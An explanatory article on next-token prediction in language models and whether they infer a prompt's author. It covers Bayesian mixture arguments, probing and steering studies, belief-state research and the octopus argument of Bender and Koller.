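# Next-token prediction and reasoning: whether a language model can infer who wrote its prompt

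## What next-token prediction is, and who counts as a prompt's author

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Developers build one by training a neural network, which is made up of a very large number of adjustable values, on trillions of words, changing the values to improve its predictions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People wrote most of the training text, and they also write many of the prompts that the finished models receive.

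Researchers disagree about how much a prompt's author matters to the prediction. Some argue that a program cannot predict text well without working out something about where the writer comes from and what they believe and want. Others hold that the statistics of words are enough, and that any talk of a writer is the reader's interpretation. A third view is that the training task cannot settle the question, so researchers have to examine what a particular model computes.

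### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. It may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Barolo also mentions that until recently models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as numbered chunks instead of letters.

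Given the text so far, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to one and form a conditional distribution, written p(next token | text so far), where the bar means "given". Shardlow and Przybyła (2022), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, illustrate it with the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, cut off at "in want of a". Any reader would rate "car" or "house" well above "quickly" or "was", and a language model expresses that sort of judgement as probabilities. To generate text, the program picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Always picking the most likely token gives dull and repetitive prose, so most systems draw at random, with more likely tokens coming up more often.

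Training needs a score for each prediction. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is

loss = −ln p(the token that actually came next).

Barolo supposes a model that, after "The study found that", gives 8% to "participants" and 3% to "students". The loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if the document continues with "participants", and −ln 0.03, or about 3.51, if it continues with "students". Had the model given the correct word 50%, the loss would have been 0.69, and at 100% it would have been zero. The loss thus measures surprise, and training adjusts the model in small steps to reduce the average surprise over the whole collection of text.

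The formula contains no term for a writer, but it favours anything that improves the prediction, including information the text doesn't state. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, give the example of a story in which friends meet at a bar and "ordered a". A predictor that uses only the last few words cannot take the bar into account, so it has to allow for a three-course menu as much as for a beer. They therefore treat every document as having a latent context, an unobserved quantity that affects word choice and that a model can estimate from the words it has seen. *Friends in a bar* is one such context, and the writer may be another. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the latent traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and adds that inferring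 them can make the speaker's text easier to predict.

### From base model to chat model

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, which uses next-token prediction alone. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions.

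In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example conversations, each with a request and a good reply, and continue training the model with the same loss. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model of this sort, was trained on roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human writers, according to Barolo, while later systems often use millions of examples, many of them machine-made. Developers commonly compute the loss on the reply alone. In the medical system of *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), for instance, a mask removes the user's tokens and the system's instructions from the calculation. The model still receives the user's words as input, but it is no longer trained to predict them.

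The next stage is reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high score. With human feedback, people compare several replies to one prompt, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce replies that the second network rates highly. For mathematics and code, developers can instead reward answers that pass an automatic check. This kind of training also produces models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

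The result is a chat model. It still assigns probabilities to next tokens, but they no longer estimate how a document in the training data would continue, because feedback from raters and automatic checks has also shaped them.

### Continuing an author and answering one

A prompt is the text someone gives to a model, and its author is the person or system that wrote it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, from January 2022, compares two models' responses to a prompt asking for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict text, responded with more requests like it, beginning with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and continuing with relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT's reply began with "People went to the moon".

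GPT-3's output is a reasonable continuation of the prompt, though it would disappoint someone who wanted an answer. A person who has typed one such line may well be writing a list. The base model wrote what the prompt's author might have written next, while InstructGPT wrote as whoever the author was addressing. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told the news site Axios that predicting the next word is "very different" from doing what a user wants (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022).

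A base model can write either side of a dialogue, depending on where the prompt ends. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers get a rudimentary assistant from a base model by formatting the prompt as a dialogue that ends at the label for the assistant's turn, sometimes after sample conversations in which the assistant is helpful. In the experiments in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), the transcript instead ends at the label for the user, and the base model writes the user's next message.

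Knowing about the author helps both in continuing a text and in replying to it, but for different reasons. Someone who continues a text needs to know the writer's spelling, vocabulary, opinions and mistakes, because the next words are supposed to be the writer's own. Someone who replies needs to know these only as far as a good reply depends on them. The answer about the moon should suit a six-year-old, but how the adult who asked would have spelled "colour" hardly matters.

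Chat training measurably changes how models process the two sides of a conversation. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, a model's expected loss on the next token, which reflects its uncertainty. Across five chat models, entropy was lower in the assistant's turns than in the user's. In another test, the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B read answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and four other models. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, while the base version of Llama showed almost no such gap. In OLMo-3, whose developers released its intermediate stages, the gap first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and only in text labeled as the assistant's. These findings concern a model's response to its own writing and provide little evidence about what, if anything, it computes about the user.

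In a chat, the prompt's author is usually the user, but a prompt can have several authors. A company may have put instructions at the top, the user may have pasted in a colleague's email, and the model wrote the earlier replies. Sometimes no person writes the user's messages. In the conversations G. and Lindsey measured, a small language model played the user, so the user had no real age or home town to infer.

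### Three senses of "inference"

Engineers use "inference" to mean running a model after it has been trained, as Bengio and colleagues do. The dispute involves three other senses of the word instead, and a single message can illustrate them: "My landlord says I have to pay for the broken boiler in my flat. Is that right?"

*Updating probabilities.* Suppose that 30% of people who send such messages are British and 70% American, and that the word "flat" turns up in 80% of the British messages and 2% of the American ones. After reading "flat", the probability that the writer is British is

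(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.02) ≈ 0.94.

This new figure is a posterior, the probability of a hidden fact given the evidence. It would make a base model more likely to predict "solicitor" than "attorney" later in the text, and a chat model more likely to refer to British housing law. A spam filter does the same kind of calculation, and no one takes this to mean that it has views about the people who send spam.

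A friend who read the message would probably think that the writer suspects the landlord is wrong, does not know the law, and hopes to hear that they don't have to pay the bill. By attributing these mental states to the writer, the friend can explain why the writer asked and predict what the writer will do next, such as press for a second opinion if the answer is unwelcome.

*Drawing a conclusion for a reason.* The writer has a landlord; people who live in homes they own do not have landlords; so the writer rents. The conclusion rests on the premises. If the message turned out to be a line from a play, someone who had reasoned this way would lose the first premise and drop the conclusion. A lucky guess or a fixed habit might produce the same true sentence, but losing the premise would not change it.

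Any of these can occur without the others. A posterior over nationality involves no beliefs or wishes, and people often sense that a correspondent is annoyed without being able to give a reason. But "infer" is used for all of them, and arguments about language models often shift from one meaning to another. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent behind a text. Here "infer" covers both updating over hidden variables and attributing mental states. Shardlow and Przybyła imagine a model that correctly answers "Manchester" when asked for the city with the oldest train station. They object that it has merely learned from texts in which those words occur together, with no grasp of what a station is. Their objection is about understanding, so it could be right even if the model shifts its probabilities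 according to who seems to be writing.

### Theory of mind, for people and for text

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict what they will do. It is easiest to see when a belief is false. Anna leaves her keys in a drawer, and her brother moves them to the hall while she is out. An observer with a theory of mind expects her to look in the drawer. The ability is called a "theory" because nobody can see a belief directly, so the observer has to suppose one to explain what Anna does.

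Readers do something similar with less evidence, since they can't see or hear the writer and often can't ask questions. From the text, they infer what the writer takes for granted, who the intended audience is, and where the writer is bluffing. They also infer communicative intent, meaning what the writer wants a reader to believe or do as a result of the text. "Theory of mind for text" would be the ability to make such inferences and use them, whether the reader is a person or a program.

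Inferring who wrote a text differs from keeping track of the people in it. Marks and colleagues give a short passage completed by a base model, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has long wanted it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. They hold that producing the completion requires a model of what Linda and David believe and want, and also of the story's implicit author. But the passage states that Linda is unaware, while the only sign of the author is the decision to tell a story of quiet betrayal. A program could keep track of Linda and David without modelling the author, and whether the completion requires any of these models is itself in dispute.

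### Activations, probes and steering

A model converts each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, from a dozen in some small early models to more than a hundred in some large ones. Each layer updates a token's list using the lists for the tokens before it. By the upper layers, "bank" has different numbers in a sentence about a river than in one about a deposit. These numbers are called activations. They change with every prompt, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training. The activations must contain anything the model infers about a prompt's author.

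A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the standard linear form as Wh + b, where h is the list of activations and W and b are numbers fitted to examples. To look for the user's age, researchers would gather messages from writers of known age, record the activations for each, fit the probe on some of the messages and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, a simple formula can recover age from the activations. However, the probe may be relying on something correlated with age, such as a fondness for certain topics, and the model may not use that information when it answers.

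Steering tests whether a model uses a particular direction in its activation space. Researchers choose the direction, very often the difference between the average activations for two groups of texts, and push the activations along it while the model runs. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write the change to an activation h as h → h + a‖h‖w, where w is the direction, ‖h‖ is the length of h and a sets the strength of the push. If the output changes in the expected way, the direction has some causal effect on it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction that separates a chat model's default character from other roles. When they pushed models away from the default end, the models more readily took on another identity. A strong push can also disrupt unrelated parts of the model's behavior, so Sadeghi and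 Becker compare directions only at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

A probe can detect a property in a model's activations even when steering along the same direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) started from the finding that gamblers take different risks after a loss on paper than after a loss they have settled. From 756 pairs of prompts, they computed a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, that separated open (unsettled) accounts from closed (settled) ones, including in new prompts. They then pushed the activations along this direction while the model chose how much to bet. Some bets moved, but the median change was zero at every strength they tried, and pushing the opposite way did not reverse the effect. In Sadeghi and Becker's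 main tests, on three models and with truthfulness and sentiment as the properties, steering did work, but the direction that best detected the property always differed from the one that best changed the model's behaviour.

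## The view that accurate prediction requires inferring the writer

In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that a system trained to predict human writing might match people but never surpass them. Sutskever disagreed. He said that if a network is good enough, you can ask it what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, and it can probably extrapolate the answer from data about ordinary people, even if no such person exists. He thought prediction was a deeper task than it looks, because "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind that token. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a transcript of his conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, he describes training on internet text as learning a world model. In a talk published by Stanford eCorner (2023), he calls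 very accurate prediction the way to "operationalize understanding".

The words of a text depend on what its writer knew and didn't know, and on what the writer wanted a reader to take away. On this view, a program that keeps lowering its loss must therefore eventually pick up on such facts. The argument can be stated exactly using only elementary probability.

### A prediction as an average over authors

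Suppose that every text has one author from a fixed list of candidates. The next token must then come from one of them, and since these cases do not overlap, their probabilities add up:

p(next | text) = Σ p(author, next | text),

where Σ means a sum over all the candidates. The probability of two things together is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first, so each term splits in two:

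p(next | text) = Σ p(author | text) × p(next | author, text).

Here p(author | text) is the posterior over authors. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to p(author) × p(text | author), which is how common such authors are times how likely each was to write the text so far. The other factor, p(next | author, text), is the probability that a given author would write a particular token next. The ideal prediction is the average of these probabilities across authors, weighted by the posterior.

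The writer of the message about the broken boiler is British with probability 0.94 once the word "flat" has appeared. If British writers who mention a lawyer say "solicitor" 90% of the time and "attorney" otherwise, and Americans say "solicitor" only 10% of the time, the weighted average for "solicitor" is 0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.10 ≈ 0.85. A predictor that treats all writers alike uses the overall shares of 30% British and 70% American, which give 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.34. If the word is "solicitor", the loss is 0.16 for the predictor that infers the writer and 1.08 for the one that doesn't. The second predictor does better when the word is "attorney", but its average loss on the word over all messages of this kind is higher by about 0.56.

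Ignoring the posterior adds no loss if the possible authors would all write the same thing next, because the posterior then drops out of the formula. Kong and colleagues give the example of "Yesterday, the weather", which almost anyone would continue with "was". Hong (2026) states the general rule in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*. When a model's internal state leaves out something that changes the ideal prediction p, the extra loss is the average of Σ p ln(p/q), where q is the best prediction that the remaining information allows. Leaving out information that doesn't change p adds no loss. The quantity Σ p ln(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the 0.56 above is an instance of it.

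Training pushes a model towards the weighted average. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove that if some hidden quantity stays fixed within each sequence, the predictor with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss is exactly the posterior-weighted average over that quantity. This is because the average loss for any given text is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, and the true ones can be written as this weighted average. As they remark, the theorem does not show whether a particular network can represent or learn the best predictor.

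They tested this on tasks with a known ideal answer. In one, each sequence came from a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, and the network had to predict the output for an input that had not yet appeared in the sequence. The ideal predictor spreads its probability evenly over the unused outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such pairings, and the network trained on 100,000 of them, so it could not have memorised the answers. Small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, matched the ideal probabilities almost exactly. Simpler networks of similar size missed by a wide margin despite training on the same objective, so the result depends on the type of network as well as the objective.

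### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Andreas makes the argument about actual language models. In his view, the beliefs, desires and intentions they infer are only approximate and partial, and may belong to people mentioned in the text as well as to its author. He also claims that what a model infers affects what it writes next, as a person's state of mind affects what they say.

His account of writers comes from the belief-desire-intention model, which the philosopher Michael Bratman developed in the 1980s. An agent has beliefs, which one can write as probabilities over ways the world might be, and desires, which rank possible futures. From these the agent forms intentions, and some of the intentions are communicative. Andreas turns this into a recipe for producing a collection of texts:

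1. Draw an agent, with beliefs B and desires D, from the population of writers.
2. Draw a communicative intention I from p(I | B, D).
3. Draw a text U from p(U | I).

Andreas argues that a model trained only on texts should, if it predicts them well, come to encode something like the writers' beliefs, desires and intentions, just as models come to encode grammatical structure that nobody labels for them. His example is a model that has just written "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue plausibly, the model has to predict what else a person who believes this would believe, even though the belief is false and presumably rare in the training data.

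Andreas uses "belief" to mean only that some part of a system's state carries information about what the agent has observed, so a robot's mapping software also has beliefs. He doesn't attribute beliefs to the language model as a whole, because it learned from millions of people who contradict one another. In his account, beliefs exist only for the agent that the current text suggests.

### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

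Andreas illustrates the idea with an invented encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, including the statements that contradict each other. Each article lists statements that its one author believes, but not the author's type.

With a few added assumptions, one can work out by hand what an ideal reader would conclude. Let the two sets be equally large and have no statement in common, and let authors pick each statement at random, with repeats allowed. Before reading anything, the reader gives each type a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first statement comes from set A. An A-type author always writes such a statement, a B-type author never does, and an O-type author does so half the time. Bayes' rule gives

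p(A-type | one A-statement) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3,

which leaves 1/3 for the O-type. The mixture formula then gives the probability that the next statement also comes from set A: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Each further A-statement halves the weight of the O-type relative to the A-type.

| A-statements read, with no B-statements | A-type author | B-type author | O-type author | Next statement from set A |
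|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 9/10 |
| 5 | 32/33 | 0 | 1/33 | 65/66 |

A reader who ignored authorship would give an A-statement a probability of 1/2 every time, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on the choice of set. Once the author's type is clear, this loss is zero for articles by A-type and B-type authors and still 0.69 for articles by O-type authors, so the average falls to 0.23.

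Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained an LSTM on them, an older kind of language model that reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Of the articles the trained model wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type and 36% only with an O-type. An exact copy of the process that generated the training articles would give almost exactly a third each. A linear probe of the network's state at the fifth statement recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy on new articles.

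That is about as well as anyone could do. After five statements, an ideal reader errs only if an O-type author happened to pick all five from the same set. An O-type author does this with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, and a third of the authors are O-types, so the reader errs in 1/48 of articles. The best possible accuracy is therefore 47/48, or about 98%.

To test how the network's state affects its output, Andreas set the starting state to the network's average state for A-type articles. The network then wrote A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text the rest of the time.

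The experiment is a clear example of a network inferring a hidden fact about an author from text alone and using it. But the authors are very simple. A program could identify an author's type with the same 98% accuracy by recording only whether an A-statement has appeared and whether a B-statement has. The authors have no goals and no audience, so the result shows that the network updates probabilities over a hidden variable, but it can't show that a model attributes a state of mind to anyone.

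### Reviewers and Professor Smith

Product reviews resemble the encyclopedia in that reviewers contradict one another, but each review is mostly consistent. In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained an LSTM to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without showing it the star ratings. As Andreas recounts, they found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. In tests on film reviews, the value of this "sentiment neuron" alone distinguished positive from negative ratings with 92% accuracy. The network wrote glowing reviews when the researchers fixed the unit at its highest value and scathing ones when they fixed it at its lowest.

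This was early evidence that prediction alone can make a network represent something about the writer. A reviewer's opinion of the product affects words throughout the review, so tracking that opinion helps the network predict the text. However, the neuron tracked the attitude expressed in the text. A paid reviewer who privately hated the product would produce the same value as a delighted customer if both wrote the same praise.

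Andreas's evidence about desires comes from a test by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, made up of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the model they tested answered about 38% truthfully. When the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought about them carefully, the figure rose to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories brought it below 20%. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so the model could evidently give more true answers than it did by default, depending on who seemed to be writing. Larger models did worse than smaller ones with the ordinary prompt, which makes sense if they were better at predicting what mistaken people write.

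### Learning from examples in a prompt

Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Nobody had trained it to do this from examples. The ability is called in-context learning, and Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, derive it from the same kind of mixture. They assume that each training document has a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, that governs how one token leads to another. To predict the later sentences of a document, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones, and it can then do the same with a prompt:

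p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

This is the mixture formula with a concept in place of the author, and an integral in place of the sum because concepts may vary continuously.

Examples help because they shift the posterior. If a wrong concept makes each example half as likely as the right concept does, then after ten examples its weight relative to the right concept has shrunk by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the right concept dominates the average. Prompts don't look like training documents, however, since a biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still becomes optimal as examples accumulate, if each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unusual transitions between examples remove.

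Their proof assumes a model that fits its training data perfectly. To see what trained networks do, they built a small artificial dataset from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. Transformers and LSTMs trained on this dataset both learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the data. But larger networks learned better from examples than smaller ones with the same training loss, so training loss alone does not determine how well a network infers what is hidden.

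Large language models also violate conditions that exact Bayesian prediction would satisfy. If the order of some data carries no information, shuffling the data should not change the prediction. A forecast also should not drift in a predictable direction before new evidence arrives, a condition known as the martingale property. *Position* (2026), which argues for Bayesian control of AI agents, cites 2024 tests by Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes in which language models violated both conditions.

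### Belief states inside transformers

A network might produce the outputs that the mixture formula describes without representing a posterior internally. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such a posterior in the activations.

They start from the point that knowing how a process works is only half of predicting it. Consider a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit forever. Someone who knows the rule but joins midway still has to find out where in the cycle the process is. Two 1s in a row settle it: they can only be the fixed 1 and a random 1, so the next digit is 0. An ideal observer keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state, and revises it with every token. If η is the list of these probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the chances of emitting token x while moving from each hidden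 state to each other one, the revised belief is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones and the division makes the probabilities add up to one again.

Shai and colleagues' main experiment used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For this process, the ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal. The researchers trained a small transformer only to predict the next token, then fitted a linear map from its 64 activations to the ideal beliefs. The map's outputs reproduced the fractal, which became sharper during training as the loss fell. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal did not appear.

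Another process emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the two match. Different belief states in this process often imply the same prediction for the next token, yet the transformer represented them differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but only loosely matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The information was spread over several layers. Shai and colleagues explain that a distinction that doesn't affect the next token may matter for a later one. This supports the case for inferring authors, since a writer's opinion on page one may not affect the text until page five. However, a transformer may not need to carry such information along, because it can look back at the earlier text, while an LSTM has only its running summary. Shai and colleagues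 treat the claim that transformers must carry it as a hypothesis.

They suggest that users fit the same scheme. To the extent that different users appear in the training data, a model must work out from the prompt which user it is dealing with and what state that user is in. They expect the theory to predict how quickly a model adapts to a new user, but their experiments did not include one. The processes they used had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They found belief states but did not test whether the network computes them by Bayes' rule. A network can also predict well without storing beliefs in this form. They cite a hand-built transformer that solves the matching-digits task, in which the beliefs cannot be read out linearly. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer a reason why trained networks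 still tend towards linear encodings, which is that the standard loss and the usual method of adjusting the weights together favour them in a simplified model of text.

Later work has studied settings closer to real language, and its results are less clear-cut. A writer has many traits at once, and *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that small transformers represent separate hidden factors in perpendicular sets of directions. This saves space but loses accuracy when the factors depend on one another, and early in training the networks separated even dependent factors this way. In ordinary pretrained models, *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) found that the directions for different variables overlap.

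In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a Google model write ordinary-looking text while he steered it, at every token, along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, moving to one of its two neighbours on a ring. He then trained a small transformer on 400,000 of these texts and compared it with an ideal observer that had full knowledge of the process. A linear map from the transformer's activations recovered about half of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs (R² = 0.49). The map identified the active direction correctly 57.7% of the time, against 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for chance. A network trained on text where the direction jumped at random still reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test, so most of the success came from recognising each direction's effect on the words, and only a little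 from knowing which direction was likely to follow. A hidden influence on natural-looking text can therefore be partly recovered from the activations of a network trained only to predict.

Large pretrained models show related behaviour. *Stories in Space* (2026) tracked models' beliefs through freeform stories and found that the beliefs moved smoothly through a low-dimensional space. Linear probes could predict the models' behaviour in this space, and steering could change the course of their beliefs. The paper limits its conclusion to simple cases.

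### How closely real models follow Bayes' rule

The test closest to inferring a prompt's author involves inferring a user's preferences. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a task from earlier work in which a simulated user chooses among three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user gives each of these a hidden weight. An ideal assistant updates its probabilities for the weights after every choice and recommends a flight accordingly. The recommendations of Google's Gemma 2 9B matched the ideal assistant's only slightly more often than chance, which is one time in three. Fine-tuning on users' actual choices raised the match rate to 69%, while fine-tuning on the ideal assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%.

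Training on actual choices is closer to next-token prediction, because a text records what its author wrote but not the probabilities of the alternatives. A theorem by Agarwal and colleagues implies that unlimited training of this kind would lead to the ideal probabilities for the user's choices. In practice the model improved but stayed well short of them. Probes found beliefs about the user's weights in both fine-tuned models. When Tsvilodub and colleagues transplanted beliefs from the model trained on ideal recommendations into the model trained on actual choices, the second model's recommendations improved but were still worse than the first's.

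*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on problems that explicitly required them to update probabilities from evidence. In one, the prompt described eight invented classes of protein and the exact probabilities of various test results, and the model had to identify a hidden protein from up to six tests. In the other, the model played twenty questions about animals. Five open models that answered without writing out any reasoning all strayed from Bayes' rule after a few pieces of evidence. By the end, they gave the correct answer over 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an ideal player did. When three of the models could reason first, their posteriors on the simpler protein problems became nearly exact, and one model matched the ideal player throughout. On harder problems that require simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results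 until the researchers let it run code, and then it also came close to the ideal.

The mixture argument is about what happens within a single prediction, which is a different ability from writing out Bayes' rule. The scores without reasoning are more relevant, but they are still imperfect evidence, because the probabilities a model reports for a protein may not be the ones that shape its predictions of ordinary text.

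Other tests of reported probabilities also find rough agreement with Bayes' rule and persistent departures from it. In mock trials, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models' reported beliefs correlated moderately with approximate Bayesian ones. The departures remained when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes' rule. In judgements about people, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found GPT-4o and Claude broadly accurate, with statistically significant deviations. But nearly all the models' likelihood ratios in that study were infinite, because the models gave the evidence zero probability under one of the two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then gives 100% or 0% whatever the prior probability, which makes agreement easy.

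### What the argument establishes

The mixture formula is a theorem, and it implies that an ideal predictor's output must reflect everything the text reveals about the author that affects later tokens. Two authors who would continue every text in the same way are interchangeable for prediction, even if their private thoughts differ. A writer's unexpressed motive matters only if it is likely to change a later word.

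Trained networks fall short of this ideal for several reasons. Andreas notes that learning hidden variables without labels is hard, and that programs that learn grammar this way often settle on the wrong structure. A network also does a fixed amount of computation per token, while working out how a person would pursue a goal may require a long search. He quotes an updated GPT-3 from 2022 continuing a story whose narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died. The model wrote that the mother always made it for the narrator as a child, which no author with coherent beliefs would write. Sutskever himself told Patel (2025), in *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

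A perfect predictor need not contain anything that represents a writer. It only has to output the correct p(next | text), and the author is not a term in that quantity. A program that counted how often "solicitor" appears in messages containing "flat" would arrive at the same 0.85 without a variable for nationality. The formula also holds with the topic, the publisher or the day of the week in place of the author. Shai and colleagues make a similar point about their own processes, which is that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same stream of tokens.

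To conclude from the formula that a model must infer the writer, a defender of the view has to add a premise about limited capacity. Counting works for one pair of words, but almost every long text is new, and no table could list them all. A few facts about a writer help predict thousands of later words, so a network with limited capacity does better to store those facts than a separate link for every pair of words. The premise is plausible, and the sentiment neuron is what one would expect if it were true. It leaves open how closely the stored summary must resemble a mind. Two switches were enough to identify the author in the encyclopedia example, and critics of the view, including those who put forward the octopus argument, hold that real models also have only patterns of words.

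## The view that prediction captures the form of text and no writer's mind

The best-known case for this view is *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). They argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn its meaning. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation that pairs each expression with the communicative intents people can use it to evoke, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression.

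To understand what a speaker means, a listener works out the conventional meaning of the words, which stays the same in every context, then adds knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, "Never ask two China trips to the same party", in which a "China trip" is a person just back from China. On this definition, understanding a prompt includes inferring something about its author. If the argument succeeds, a program trained only to predict text cannot make that inference.

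### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, each alone on an island, exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns. It learns to predict how B will respond to A and notices which words appear in similar contexts. Still, if shown a coconut and a rope, O could not tell which was the coconut.

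One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because its purpose is mostly social and the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote when A mentioned ropes and nails. This may satisfy A, but only because she assumes B wrote it and works out what B would have meant. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O cannot connect her words to sticks or bears, so it cannot help. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

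They reason that A and B's intents produced the messages, but O receives only the messages and cannot test a guess about those intents. They add that children don't learn language from form alone either. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and toddlers learned a new word from someone attending to the same object as they were, but not from a voice behind a screen. This is good evidence about children, but weaker evidence about a program that reads trillions of words, which no child does.

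O has also had very little text to learn from, only the messages between two people. A language model's training text comes from millions of people and includes advice on bears, instructions for making spears, and novels that state what a character wants and then what the character does about it. Bender and Koller answer that the quantity of text is irrelevant, because people constantly form new intents and O would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. But a program can handle new messages without having memorised them, as the small transformers of Agarwal and colleagues did with pairings that were not in their training data. Current chat models give usable advice to someone facing a bear with only some sticks. Andreas replies that a single document is mostly coherent even when the whole collection is not, which explains how text could reveal something about its writer.

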